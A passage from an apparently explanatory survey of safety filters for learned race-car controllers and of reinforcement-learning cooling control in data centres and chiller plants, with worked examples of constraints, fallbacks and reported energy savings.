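*From Zero to High-Speed Racing* (2025) describes an Indy Autonomous Challenge team whose first system used pure pursuit, which steers towards a point further along the racing line. The car reached 205 kilometres per hour but strayed up to 1.5 metres from the line. The team later switched to model predictive control (MPC) for steering. In one loss of control, the front tyres were sliding and the car was running wide, so the MPC kept increasing the steering angle to bring it back. But more steering usually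 does not make a car turn more once its front tyres are past their peak grip.

*LPV-MPC for Lateral Control in Full-Scale Autonomous Racing* (2026) also uses MPC to steer an Indy Autonomous Challenge car. Its model is linear at any moment, but the coefficients change with the driving conditions.

None of these four systems relies on a single learned policy like Sophy's, though other teams may have raced with learned policies. One reason to prefer MPC is that a team can change the track limit or the assumed grip for the next lap without retraining a policy.

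## Filters that correct a learner before it leaves the track

A team can let a learned policy drive and use a predictive controller only as a safety filter, which checks the policy's commands. The driver, whether human or learned, proposes a steering and throttle command, and the filter changes the command only if following it would leave the car with no way to stay on the track. SOOPER's switching rule is similar, but it hands the rest of the episode to the baseline once the estimated cost gets too high. A filter checks every step and returns control as soon as the driver's commands are safe.

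### The smallest correction that leaves a way out

Tearle, Wabersich and colleagues (2021), in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control*, built a filter for a 1:28-scale remote-controlled car. When the driver proposes a command u_d, the filter searches for a plan of N commands, u₀ to u_{N−1}, that solves

minimise ‖u_d − u₀‖²

subject to four conditions:

- the plan starts from the car's present state and follows a model of its dynamics;
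- every command is within the limits of the steering and motor;
- every planned state is inside the track;
- the last planned state is in a safe end set.

The filter chooses the allowed plan that minimises the squared difference between its first command and the driver's command, u_d. If an allowed plan begins with u_d, the difference is zero and the driver's command goes through unchanged. The car carries out only the first command, and the rest of the plan is an escape route. In practice, Tearle and colleagues also add a small penalty for abrupt changes.

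As long as the car moves as the model predicts, the unused part of each plan provides the next fallback, whatever the driver proposes. Learning MPC reuses its plans in the same way, but it takes the extra command at the end from an earlier lap. Here, that command comes from a controller that keeps the car in the end set.

### A corner entry with the throttle open

The earlier car needs 40 metres to slow from 30 to 10 metres per second as it approaches a hairpin. The filter checks commands every 0.1 seconds, and the driver keeps asking for an acceleration of 5 metres per second squared.

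One step at that acceleration uses about 3 metres and raises the speed to 30.5 metres per second, from which braking takes 41.5 metres, so the car needs about 44.5 metres in total. If the hairpin is 60 metres away, the filter lets the command through. If it is 44 metres away, the filter reduces the acceleration to about 3.3 metres per second squared, the largest value that still leaves enough room to brake.

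On the next step, the car is 41 metres from the hairpin and needs all 41 to slow down, so the filter has to brake as hard as possible for two seconds, regardless of the driver's input. Making the smallest correction at each step can therefore lead to an abrupt intervention soon afterwards.

As in learning MPC, a short plan limits the car's speed. If each plan covered one second and had to end at 10 metres per second, the filter would hold the car to about 20 metres per second, even on a long straight. A longer plan or a larger end set would let it go faster. Tearle and colleagues' filter plans 60 steps ahead at 80 steps a second, or 0.75 seconds, so the car's speed depends heavily on the end set.

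### A safe end state for a moving car

Tearle and colleagues' filter requires every plan to end in a set of states close to driving along the centre line at a constant speed. Requiring plans to end at a standstill would also be safe, but it would keep the car slow. A simple controller corrects any deviation in position, heading, speed or yaw rate, and the end set is the largest ellipsoid they could find for which this controller keeps a car that starts inside from leaving. The controller serves as a baseline policy, but it only has to be safe near the centre line.

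The researchers computed the set from linear approximations of the car at 21 curvatures, from a straight to bends with a radius of 0.4 metres. They then searched for a state from which the full nonlinear model would leave the set. A thousand searches from random starting points found none, which is good evidence, but not a proof, that no such state exists.

The theory covers each stretch of constant curvature separately. Where a straight meets a bend, the target state changes suddenly, so a car inside the old end set may be outside the new one. Tearle and colleagues found that the controller handled this in practice.

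The track limit applies to the two front corners of a box around the car, which must stay within 0.4 metres of the centre line. A car whose tail slides over the edge can still satisfy this rule. The limit is a hard constraint in the theory, but the software softens both it and the end-set condition so that the planner can always return an answer.

In the first experiment, a person drove the car with a joystick. The filter left the commands almost unchanged until the driver deliberately failed to steer round corners and swerved towards the wall. It then corrected the steering and throttle, and the car stayed inside the boundaries for the whole lap.

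In the second experiment, a neural network learned to imitate a racing MPC. After each episode, the MPC computed its own command for every state the network had visited, and the network trained on those commands. In the first episode, the network's commands would have made the car cut corners, so the filter intervened repeatedly. By about the fifth, the filter made almost no major interventions. The paper shows the size of the corrections on maps of the track but gives no intervention rate. *Chronos and CRS* (2022) includes the same kind of filter in a software framework for miniature cars.

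### A safety value for every state

Tearle and colleagues' filter solves an optimisation problem at every step and needs the car's exact position. *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* (Chen, Francis and colleagues, 2021) avoids both requirements with a learned "safety value" that a filter can look up from a camera image and the car's speed.

Let l(x) be the distance from a car in state x to the edge of the track, positive on the track and negative off it. For a car on an oval, *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) sets l(x) to 3 metres minus the car's distance from the centre line. The safety value V(x) is the smallest l the car will reach if it drives as safely as possible from x.

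If V(x) is zero or positive, some way of driving keeps the car on the track. If it is negative, the car will leave the track whatever the driver does. V(x) can be negative even when the car is in the middle of the road, as it would be in the hairpin example if the car were still travelling at 30 metres per second 39 metres from the bend.

The method, called SAGE, learns Q(x, u), the safety value when the car takes action u now and a separate safety policy drives afterwards. Its update is

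new Q(x, u) = (1 − γ) l(x) + γ min(l(x), Q(x′, u′)),

where x′ is the next state and u′ is the safety policy's action there. With γ = 1, the new value is the smaller of the present distance and the next state's value. A future excursion therefore makes the value negative at every earlier step that leads to it.

A smaller γ weakens the warning. In this example, the car leaves the track at step 4 even though the safety policy is driving:

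| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the edge (m) | 5 | 4 | 2 | −1 |
| Safety value, γ = 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Safety value, γ = 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.13 | −0.55 | −1 |

The first two states look safe at γ = 0.85. Chen and colleagues start training with this value because discounting helps the updates converge, then raise γ to 1.

The filter accepts the learner's action if Q(x, u) is at least a margin ε, and otherwise uses the safety policy's action. The margin replaces the cost threshold d, but it is a distance and gives the car no budget of excursions to use up over a lap.

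### From a simple car model to camera images

Chen and colleagues first computed a safe set from a model with two variables for position, one for speed and one for heading, in which the tyres never slide. A program calculated the safety value of each state on a grid, working backwards from the track boundary. The corresponding safety policy brakes and steers towards the centre line as hard as possible.

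Chen and colleagues tested this filter on a simulated version of the 3.8-kilometre Thruxton circuit in England, using a driver that chose commands at random. Without the filter, the driver completed 0.5 per cent of a lap. With a margin of 4.2 metres, it completed more than 80 per cent according to the paper's text, although the results table gives an average of 64 per cent. With a margin of 3 metres, the table gives 36 per cent. They chose 4.2 metres for this filter based on these tests.

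With the same filter, a learning driver could initially complete close to 80 per cent of a lap, compared with just over 5 per cent without it, but it drove at less than 10 kilometres per hour. As it learned to drive faster, it completed less of the lap. At higher speeds, braking and steering as hard as possible made the car lose grip and spin, which the simple model could not predict.

SAGE learned its safety values and safety policy from the simulated car's actual behaviour. A neural network reduced each camera image to 32 numbers, which the method combined with the car's speed. Training also required the distance to the track's edge, which Chen and colleagues assume sensors or a vision system can supply. The learned filter started from random weights rather than the simple model's safe set, though Chen and colleagues expect that in practice a team would start from a model or recorded data.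 The filter's margin was 3 metres, roughly the length of the car.

| Driver | Share of lap completed | Average speed (km/h) |
|---|---|---|
| Learner without a filter | 62% | 48.0 |
| Learner with model-based filter, 4.2 m margin | 49% | 33.8 |
| Learner with model-based filter, 3 m margin | 26% | 49.7 |
| SAGE, 3 m margin | 80% | 53.3 |
| MPC | 100% | 45.1 |
| Human | 100% | 79.3 |

SAGE was faster than the MPC but less reliable, and its completion rate had a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. The paper does not count infractions on this track, but an episode ends when the car leaves the track, hits something or stops making progress, so the completion rate shows indirectly that SAGE still failed on some laps. On two Safety Gym tasks, SAGE had far fewer violations than the three methods Chen and colleagues compared it with, but it lost some performance because it could not use a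 permitted number of violations.

### Infractions on a new track

*Learn-to-Race Challenge 2022* (Francis, Chen and colleagues, 2022) reports infraction counts from a competition in the same simulator. An infraction occurs when two wheels leave the drivable area, the car hits something, or the car fails to make enough progress. At Thruxton, 12 of the 23 entrants on the single-camera leaderboard completed the course with no infractions, and the fastest of these averaged 152 kilometres per hour.

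The best teams then moved to a Las Vegas track that was new to their controllers, with an hour to practise. Five of the eight single-camera entrants completed it without an infraction, and the fastest averaged 93 kilometres per hour. But a clean record on one track was weak evidence of safety on another. One entrant that had driven Thruxton without an infraction at 116 kilometres per hour averaged about ten infractions in Las Vegas and completed none of the track's segments.

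The leading entrants used vision models to find the road and MPC or hand-tuned controllers to drive, instead of a single learned policy. The winner on the multi-camera leaderboard required that under each plan the car could slow to a cornering speed of 10 metres per second by the end of the visible road. This condition serves much the same purpose as Tearle and colleagues' end set.

### Mapping actions to what the tyres permit

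A filter can also protect a limit of the vehicle instead of the edge of the track. Wang, Yuan and Sun (2024), in *Learning Autonomous Race Driving with Action Mapping Reinforcement Learning*, use the friction circle, a simple model of how tyres share their grip between cornering and changing speed:

√(forward acceleration² + sideways acceleration²) ≤ μg.

With their friction coefficient of μ = 1.15, a car cornering at 1g has about 0.57g left for braking.

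The policy chooses a throttle or brake command and a steering speed, each between −1 and 1. Before training, Wang and colleagues used a model of the car to build a table of the largest permitted action at 200 speeds, 200 steering angles and 200 action directions. If an action exceeds the limit, the mapping scales it down without changing the ratio of throttle or braking to steering.

In one example, the car is travelling at 15.4 metres per second with its front wheels turned by 7.9 degrees. Braking at 75 per cent while steering at 25 per cent of the maximum steering speed would exceed the friction limit. This action has a length of about 0.79. If the table allowed a maximum length of 0.5, the mapping would reduce the braking to about 47 per cent and the steering to about 16 per cent.

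Wang and colleagues compared the mapping with a reward penalty and with a safety layer, which corrects actions using a learned linear approximation of the limit. They ran each method with two learning algorithms, TD3 and PPO, on a simulated five-corner track. The table lists violations as the average number of episodes per training trial that ended because the car exceeded the friction limit.

| Method | Best lap, TD3 (s) | Violations, TD3 | Best lap, PPO (s) | Violations, PPO |
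|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward penalty | 47.28 | 252 | 39.67 | 304 |
| Safety layer | 44.26 | 123 | 39.54 | 135 |
| Action mapping | 36.94 | 0 | 37.76 | 0 |

The zeros follow largely from the design, because the simulator used the same car model that produced the table of permitted actions. The study did not include a real car, whose grip would vary.

The mapping also does not account for upcoming corners. A car can approach a hairpin much too fast without exceeding its grip on the straight, and then run off the track while the mapping limits its steering. Wang and colleagues still use a 100-point reward penalty to discourage leaving the track. With TD3 and the mapping, 90 per cent of evaluation runs eventually completed two laps without a fault, while every other method stayed below 50 per cent.

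### Bad models, slow cars and dependent learners

The spins at Thruxton show that a filter can fail when its model leaves out something important, in that case sliding tyres. A larger margin can cover some errors. A team can also adjust a filter without retraining the whole policy. When Wang and colleagues lowered the friction limit in their mapping from 1.15g to 1.0g, the same policy took a series of corners more slowly and stayed within the new limit. They warn that the car might not finish a lap if the limit were much lower.

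A filter can also be learned without a model. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) describes one trained this way in the racing simulator Assetto Corsa. The researchers deliberately put the car in dangerous situations during more than three weeks of training, which took 12.8 million steps. Learning without a model avoids errors in hand-written equations, but the researchers acknowledge that any theoretical guarantee depends on the learned safety value being valid. Collecting the same experience with a real car would be expensive and dangerous.

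A filter's effect on speed depends on how closely its limit matches the car's real one. Chen and colleagues' model-based filter made the car slow, but action mapping cut the best TD3 lap time by 22 per cent, because a learner trained with a penalty tends to stay well below the friction limit, whereas one with a filter can drive up to it.

A learner may also come to depend on the filter. If the filter reduces excessive throttle and the car still earns a good reward, the learner has no incentive to stop commanding too much. In Wang and colleagues' results, the policy commanded full throttle in two corners while the car was close to its friction limit, and the mapping reduced the command. Their algorithm stores the policy's original action with the resulting reward, so it learns that commanding full throttle works. This is acceptable if the mapping always stays in place, but removing it could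 make the car lose control.

Dependence on the filter may be less of a problem when the reward also encourages the learner to choose safe actions. Zhou, Zarrouki and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning*, trained a planner for a simulated drifting car. Their filter adjusted the curvature of the planner's requested path, and the reward penalised deviations from the intended path. The filter's corrections shrank during training. The planner learned in fewer episodes with the filter than without it, and its average deviation from the path was 26 per cent smaller.

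The filter did not make early training safe. Large errors still built up and ended episodes early, despite heavy corrections. The filter's optimisation problem does not require each plan to end in a safe set of states, and its model holds the car's speed, sideslip and yaw rate constant throughout each plan. Either could have contributed to the errors. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a team could save computing time by removing the filter after enough training, but they do not report testing the trained planner without it. They also cite drone experiments that nearly eliminated safety violations by combining a filter with reward penalties and safe resets.

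For human drivers, the way a filter intervenes matters too. Oh and colleagues compared a filter that takes over completely at the last moment with one that makes the smallest change satisfying

Q(x, u) ≥ γV(x).

Here γ controls what fraction of the safety value the car can lose in one step. At γ = 0.75, it can lose at most a quarter. If the safety value in the hairpin example is the distance left over after allowing for braking, the filter would begin reducing the throttle about 58 metres from the bend, instead of 44.5, and could increase the braking gradually. The correction is smoother, but the car loses some speed on the approach.

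Oh and colleagues tested both filters with 83 people driving a simulated BMW at Silverstone, including a control group with no filter. The gradual filter improved safety and satisfaction compared with unassisted driving, without reducing comfort or sense of control. It was at least as safe as the last-moment filter, and drivers found it more comfortable and felt more in control. Both filters used the same learned safety value, so the difference came from how they intervened.

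## Operating limits in cooling systems with an existing safe controller

Large buildings and data centres already have controllers that cool them safely but usually use more energy than necessary, much as the slow driver stays safe but loses time. A learner that replaces one of these controllers earns reward by saving energy, under constraints on temperatures, water flow and the condition of the equipment.

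Many data centres already use PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controllers. Each one adjusts a fan or valve according to how far a temperature is from its target, how long the gap has lasted and how fast it is changing. *Toward Multiphysics-Informed Machine Learning for Sustainable Data Center Operations* (2025) points out that these controllers hold a target without accounting for energy use.

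### A server floor at Google

In *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, Lazic, Lu and colleagues (2018) tested a learned controller in a large Google data centre. Dozens of air-handling units there cool hot air with chilled water and blow it into the aisles between the servers. Each unit had its own PID controller, which kept the air leaving the unit a fixed number of degrees warmer than the water entering it. The units worked independently, so some could run at full power while others did little, and a second layer of software had to rebalance them.

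The new controller chose a fan speed and a valve opening for every unit, every 30 seconds. It used MPC, the repeated short-range planning that also steers race cars, with a linear model of how the commands affect temperature and air pressure. At first the model predicted that nothing would ever change. To collect data, the system made random changes to the commands for three hours:

next command = present command + random change between −Δ and Δ, kept within a safe range.

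The safe range came from historical data, and Δ limited each change because large jumps can wear out the hardware. Both were hard constraints, during exploration and afterwards. The aisle temperatures and pressures had only a penalty that grew with the square of their distance from a target, so the planner could let them exceed the target if the energy saving was large enough.

Limiting the commands protects the temperatures only indirectly. A fan speed that was safe under the old controllers is probably safe again at a similar server load. But the ranges apply to each command separately, so they would allow every fan to run at its minimum at once, which may never have happened. Independent random changes across dozens of units are unlikely to produce that combination.

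The three hours of exploration were more useful than a week of records from the PID controllers, even though the records contained 56 times as much data. In steady operation, the controller trained on the exploration data had an average cost of 110.2, compared with 117.9 for the one trained on the PID records. The PID controllers had kept conditions so steady that their records contained little information about the effects of other commands, just as a slow driver's laps contain little information about how the car handles at higher speeds.

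Lazic and colleagues then ran the new controller for one day with the same targets as the PID controllers and compared it with a week of PID control, matching periods with similar water temperatures and server loads. The planner's objective, which it minimises, was 12 per cent higher under the new controller when the water was cool and the load light, and 31 per cent lower when the water was warm and the load heavy. Overall, the new controller cost 6 per cent less money than PID control, and a version that controlled the aisle temperature directly cost about 9 per cent less. Lazic and colleagues say that a precise figure would require longer tests. They do not describe a rule for returning control to the PID controllers.

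### Two commercial chiller plants

In 2018, a Google AI system took direct control of the cooling in several of the company's data centres. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) explains that the system checked each command against the operators' limits before sending it, and the local control system checked it again on arrival. Breaking a constraint triggered an automatic switch away from AI control, and operators could switch back to the site's old rules at any time. Google limited the system to a narrower range of conditions than it could have, accepting smaller savings for safety.

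Energy use per unit of cooling fell by about 30 per cent compared with past use. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018), an earlier system that only advised the operators had saved around 40 per cent. Comparisons with the past can credit the controller with savings from other changes, such as new equipment or milder weather.

Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) used a similar algorithm and a better test in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*. They controlled the chiller plants, which cool the water used to cool the air, at a university campus and at a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Both plants normally followed a "sequence of operations", a set of hand-written rules supplied by the building-management company Trane for when to switch equipment on and what targets to give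 it.

The learned controller chose 12 settings, including water temperatures, pump flow and the number of cooling towers in use. It had to respect 59 constraints on its commands and 24 on sensor readings. The team enforced them in different ways:

| Kind of limit | Example | How the system enforced it |
|---|---|---|
| Command | Chiller water temperature between 40 and 52°F (4.4 and 11.1°C) | It never considered commands outside the limits |
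| Sensor reading | Supply water at or below 45°F (7.2°C) | It rejected commands that it predicted would break the limit within 15 minutes |
| Equipment wear | No chiller switches on or off more than once in two hours | Hand-written rules chose the number of chillers |

Every five minutes, the controller generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that met the command limits. Ten neural networks predicted the energy use and the highest or lowest value of each constrained reading. A combination passed if

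average prediction + standard deviation of the ten predictions ≤ limit.

Suppose the networks predict a peak water temperature of 44.6°F. The combination passes if their standard deviation is 0.3°F, for a total of 44.9°F, but fails if it is 0.6°F, for a total of 45.2°F. For a lower limit, the controller subtracts the standard deviation instead of adding it.

Among the combinations that passed the constraint check, the controller usually chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use after adding a similar penalty for disagreement. On 5 per cent of steps, it explored by favouring those that passed but whose energy use was uncertain and might be low.

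One standard deviation is a modest safety margin. If prediction errors followed a normal distribution with that standard deviation, a combination that only just met the limit with this margin included would still have a 16 per cent chance of exceeding it. Luo and colleagues accepted a small amount of violation. They had found it very hard to get specific penalty values for exceeding a limit, and impossible to guarantee future readings, which depend partly on the weather.

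The old controller ran each plant by default, and an operator had to flip a switch to start the learned one. Control returned to the old controller automatically if a reading exceeded its limit by more than a tolerated amount, or if no combination of settings passed the checks. Either team could also stop the learned controller manually, and an operator had to flip the switch again to restart it.

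The two controllers alternated daily for three months at each site. Luo and colleagues discarded the first two hours after each change so that a building left warm by one controller would not worsen the other's results. They then compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The learned controller used about 9 per cent less energy at one site and 13 per cent less at the other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports the smaller saving for the campus.

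Part of the saving came from running the cooling towers harder so the chillers didn't have to work as hard, a trade-off that the old rules handled only crudely. The engineers had tuned those rules before the trial, so savings at an average plant could be larger. But the tests ran in spring- or autumn-like conditions, and the learned controller saved less when the weather was hot and the load high. The saving over a full year with a hot summer could therefore be smaller.

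### A ceiling of 27°C or 30 degree-minutes a day

In the formulation of Luo and colleagues, a constraint can apply to the maximum of a series of readings or to their sum. Their controller used maximums and minimums. Suppose a data centre's operator wants to limit the temperature of the air entering the servers, and can choose between these two rules:

- **Ceiling:** the temperature never exceeds 27°C.
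- **Allowance:** the excess over 27°C, multiplied by its duration in minutes, adds up to at most 30 degree-minutes per day.

Running one degree over the limit for 30 minutes uses the whole allowance, as does running three degrees over for 10 minutes. The next table covers a case where a cooling unit fails and a spare takes over. Each column covers five minutes, and the temperature stays at or below 27°C for the rest of the day.

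| Minutes | 0–5 | 5–10 | 10–15 | 15–20 | 20–25 | 25–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature (°C) | 26.5 | 27.5 | 29 | 29 | 27.5 | 26.5 |
| Degrees above 27°C | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Degree-minutes added | 0 | 2.5 | 10 | 10 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Total for the day | 0 | 2.5 | 12.5 | 22.5 | 25 | 25 |

The day stays within the allowance by 5 degree-minutes but exceeds the ceiling. A day cannot exceed the allowance while staying within this ceiling, because a room that never goes above 27°C uses none of the allowance. If the ceiling were 28°C, however, a room at 27.5°C all day would stay within it but use up the allowance in the first hour and reach 720 degree-minutes by midnight.

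If heat damages equipment gradually, the allowance fits better because it depends on both how hot the servers get and for how long. Under the ceiling, one minute at 27.1°C is as much a violation as a whole day at 35°C. A ceiling makes more sense for an effect that occurs as soon as the servers reach a certain temperature, such as a server shutting itself down.

The allowance alone would also permit one minute at 57°C, so an operator would probably combine it with a higher ceiling, such as 32°C. Because the allowance resets daily, a room could accumulate 30 degree-minutes just before midnight and another 30 just after. If damage grows more than proportionally with the excess temperature, the cost should too, for example as the square of the excess.

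The allowance also has to apply to each day, because an average limit of 30 would permit nine days at 0 and one at 300, like Driver B's rare bad laps. The controller has to track how much of the allowance remains, as with a lap budget, which a forecast of only the next 15 minutes does not include.

An allowance also differs from a soft constraint, which penalises violations without capping their daily total. The predictive controller in *DataCenterGym* (2026), a data-centre simulator, combines soft constraints with hard ones for heat and computing capacity.

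### Limits that nobody has written down

The limits on a cooling system often come from contracts and equipment ratings, whereas the limit on a race track is a visible white line that stays in the same place every lap. A service-level agreement, for example, can commit a data centre to certain conditions for its customers, and manufacturers' ratings cover the machinery. In Tomorrow's World Today's *New AI Software Could Cut Data Center Cooling Costs By 25%*, Viswanathan Ganesh, who works on a simulated data centre at Penn State, says that every cooling component has operating ranges "that cannot be violated".

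*Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) lists nine obstacles to using reinforcement learning outside simulators, including satisfying safety constraints. It writes the problem as a CMDP with a separate cost and threshold for each constraint, and recommends counting violations for each constraint as well as in total. With 24 limits on sensor readings, a low total could hide that one pump accounts for nearly all the violations.

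They also warn that operators often take constraints for granted and never specify them, and that violations are likely to be rare in a system's records. A learner therefore cannot discover the missing limits from the data. For example, if the old controller never let the water get too warm, its records do not show what temperature is too warm.

Luo and colleagues encountered this problem with building managers, who could easily judge whether a situation was acceptable but had never had to list every limit in advance. Some limits in the first list contradicted each other and left no permitted command. Others prohibited commands that the old controller was using. Some were so tight that both controllers violated them, so the baseline margin was negative.

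When the baseline controller violated a constraint at these sites, it was evidence that the limit was too tight, and the team worked with Trane to relax it, whereas on the track a violation by the baseline would be a reason to find a safer driver. Relaxing limits is reasonable when engineers review each change, but it would be dangerous as a routine response to violations. It also makes the energy results harder to interpret. Savings grew during the trial, and Luo and colleagues suggest more data, software fixes and cooler weather as possible reasons, but looser constraints could also have contributed.

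Some limits change from moment to moment. A formula set one upper temperature limit using several current measurements and values chosen by the manager. Other limits may change when a contract changes. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues describe learning a policy that takes the threshold as an input, which lets the user compare rewards at different thresholds before choosing one. The random starting budgets in *Saute RL* serve a similar purpose.

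### Drifting sensors and no second attempt

The equipment changes too. Dirt and mineral deposits make a chiller less efficient over months or years, and cleaning it restores the efficiency at once, so a model trained the week before the cleaning is out of date. Sensor readings also drift gradually and jump when someone recalibrates the sensors.

At one site, a chiller's own sensor read 2°F higher than the sensor on the shared supply pipe, where the upper limit was 45°F. With the chiller set to 45°F, the shared sensor read 43°F. The learned controller set the chiller to 47°F, which raised the shared reading to 45°F and used less energy. Luo and colleagues present this as a discovery, which is right if the shared sensor was accurate. But if it read 2°F low, the water was at 47°F and over the limit, even though the reading was within it.

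Other sensors failed outright, sending no data, repeating the same reading or reporting physically impossible values. The controller filled short gaps with recent readings. At Google, Lazic and colleagues used the median of each group of nearby sensors, so one broken sensor had little influence. But a median can also hide a real hot spot at one rack of servers.

A simulated car can return to the start line after a crash, but a building cannot repeat an afternoon with the same weather and occupants. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues note that real systems have no separate training environment, so exploratory actions have real consequences. Data also arrive slowly. The chiller plants produced one reading every five minutes, or 288 a day, and the managers expected the learned controller to match the old one within a few weeks. *Agile Reinforcement Learning through Separable Neural Architecture and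 Applications* (2026) uses a building simulator in which each training episode covers a year, so a thousand episodes would take a thousand years in a real building.

The old controller makes up for some of this. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues say that a learner should not explicitly rely on a fallback controller, but the chiller plants used one that could take over after a violation. SOOPER has to hand over control before the car is in danger. Water and buildings usually warm up slowly, so the old rules can take over a few minutes late and still bring the temperature down. The delay may add only a few degree-minutes above the limit.

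### Deployments in 2025 and 2026

In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a policy entirely on records from a commercial data centre's existing controllers, then used it to set the fans and valves of the cooling units. This avoids random exploration on a live server floor, but the policy has to generalise from narrow records, which had also been a weakness in Google's test. To compensate, they built physical knowledge into the model, including which sensors are close to which cooling units.

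They enforced the temperature limits through the reward, with a fixed weight on

ln(1 + exp(temperature − limit)).

This term is about 0.13 at two degrees below the limit, 0.69 at the limit and 2.13 at two degrees above it. The policy therefore loses reward before the temperature reaches the limit, but no hard constraint keeps the temperature from exceeding it. As with Sophy's off-course penalty, whether the policy stays within the limit depends on the term's weight.

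In 2,000 hours of experiments, the system saved 14 to 21 per cent of cooling energy without violating any safety or operational constraint. The test was much longer than Google's, which lasted a single day. But even if the learned policy was in control the whole time, 2,000 hours is too short to rule out a violation rate of about one a month, assuming violations occur independently.

Newer computing equipment leaves less time for a correction. When a large AI training job starts, thousands of processors can go from idle to full power within seconds. Phaidra (2026), whose chief executive, Jim Gao, co-wrote Google's 2018 announcement, says that PID control of liquid cooling responds three to five minutes late because the coolant warms slowly. In an ordinary building, slow warming gives a fallback controller time to act, but here it also delays the warning. Phaidra's learned controller monitors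 the servers' power use and adjusts the cooling before the coolant temperature rises.

Phaidra reports that its system made temperature overshoots 75 to 80 per cent smaller than well-tuned PID controllers did in live tests at NVIDIA and the cloud provider CoreWeave. Phaidra's *Liquid Cooling Agent* page says spikes fell from 5 to 6°C to about 1°C. If a coolant had a hard ceiling of 45°C, an operator expecting spikes of 5.5°C would have to aim for 39.5°C, while spikes of 1°C would allow a target of 44°C. Warmer coolant needs less chilling, so better control can save energy without a looser limit. Phaidra and CoreWeave are extending the system across CoreWeave's liquid-cooled data centres. The test results are Phaidra's own, however, and its announcement gives no measured energy saving.

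Other companies are at an earlier stage. Telecompaper's *NTT Data, Daikin begin AI cooling optimisation trial for data centres* reports a joint trial, starting in July, of a system that predicts server temperatures and adjusts the cooling.

Independent assessments remain cautious. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) concludes that evidence from deployments has lagged behind the development of algorithms. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that Google's 40 per cent figure has been criticised because it was not peer reviewed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* does not count Google's data centres as a confirmed use of reinforcement learning, although Luo and colleagues describe their own algorithm as similar to the one used there. The survey does count the two chiller plants, but as field experiments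 rather than a broad rollout.

The size of a test can also affect its result (*Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*, 2026). For example, if a new controller lets one floor warm up, cool air from neighbouring floors may partly cool it, and the energy saved on that floor is then used elsewhere. Measuring the energy use of the whole chiller plant, as Luo and colleagues did, avoids much of this problem.
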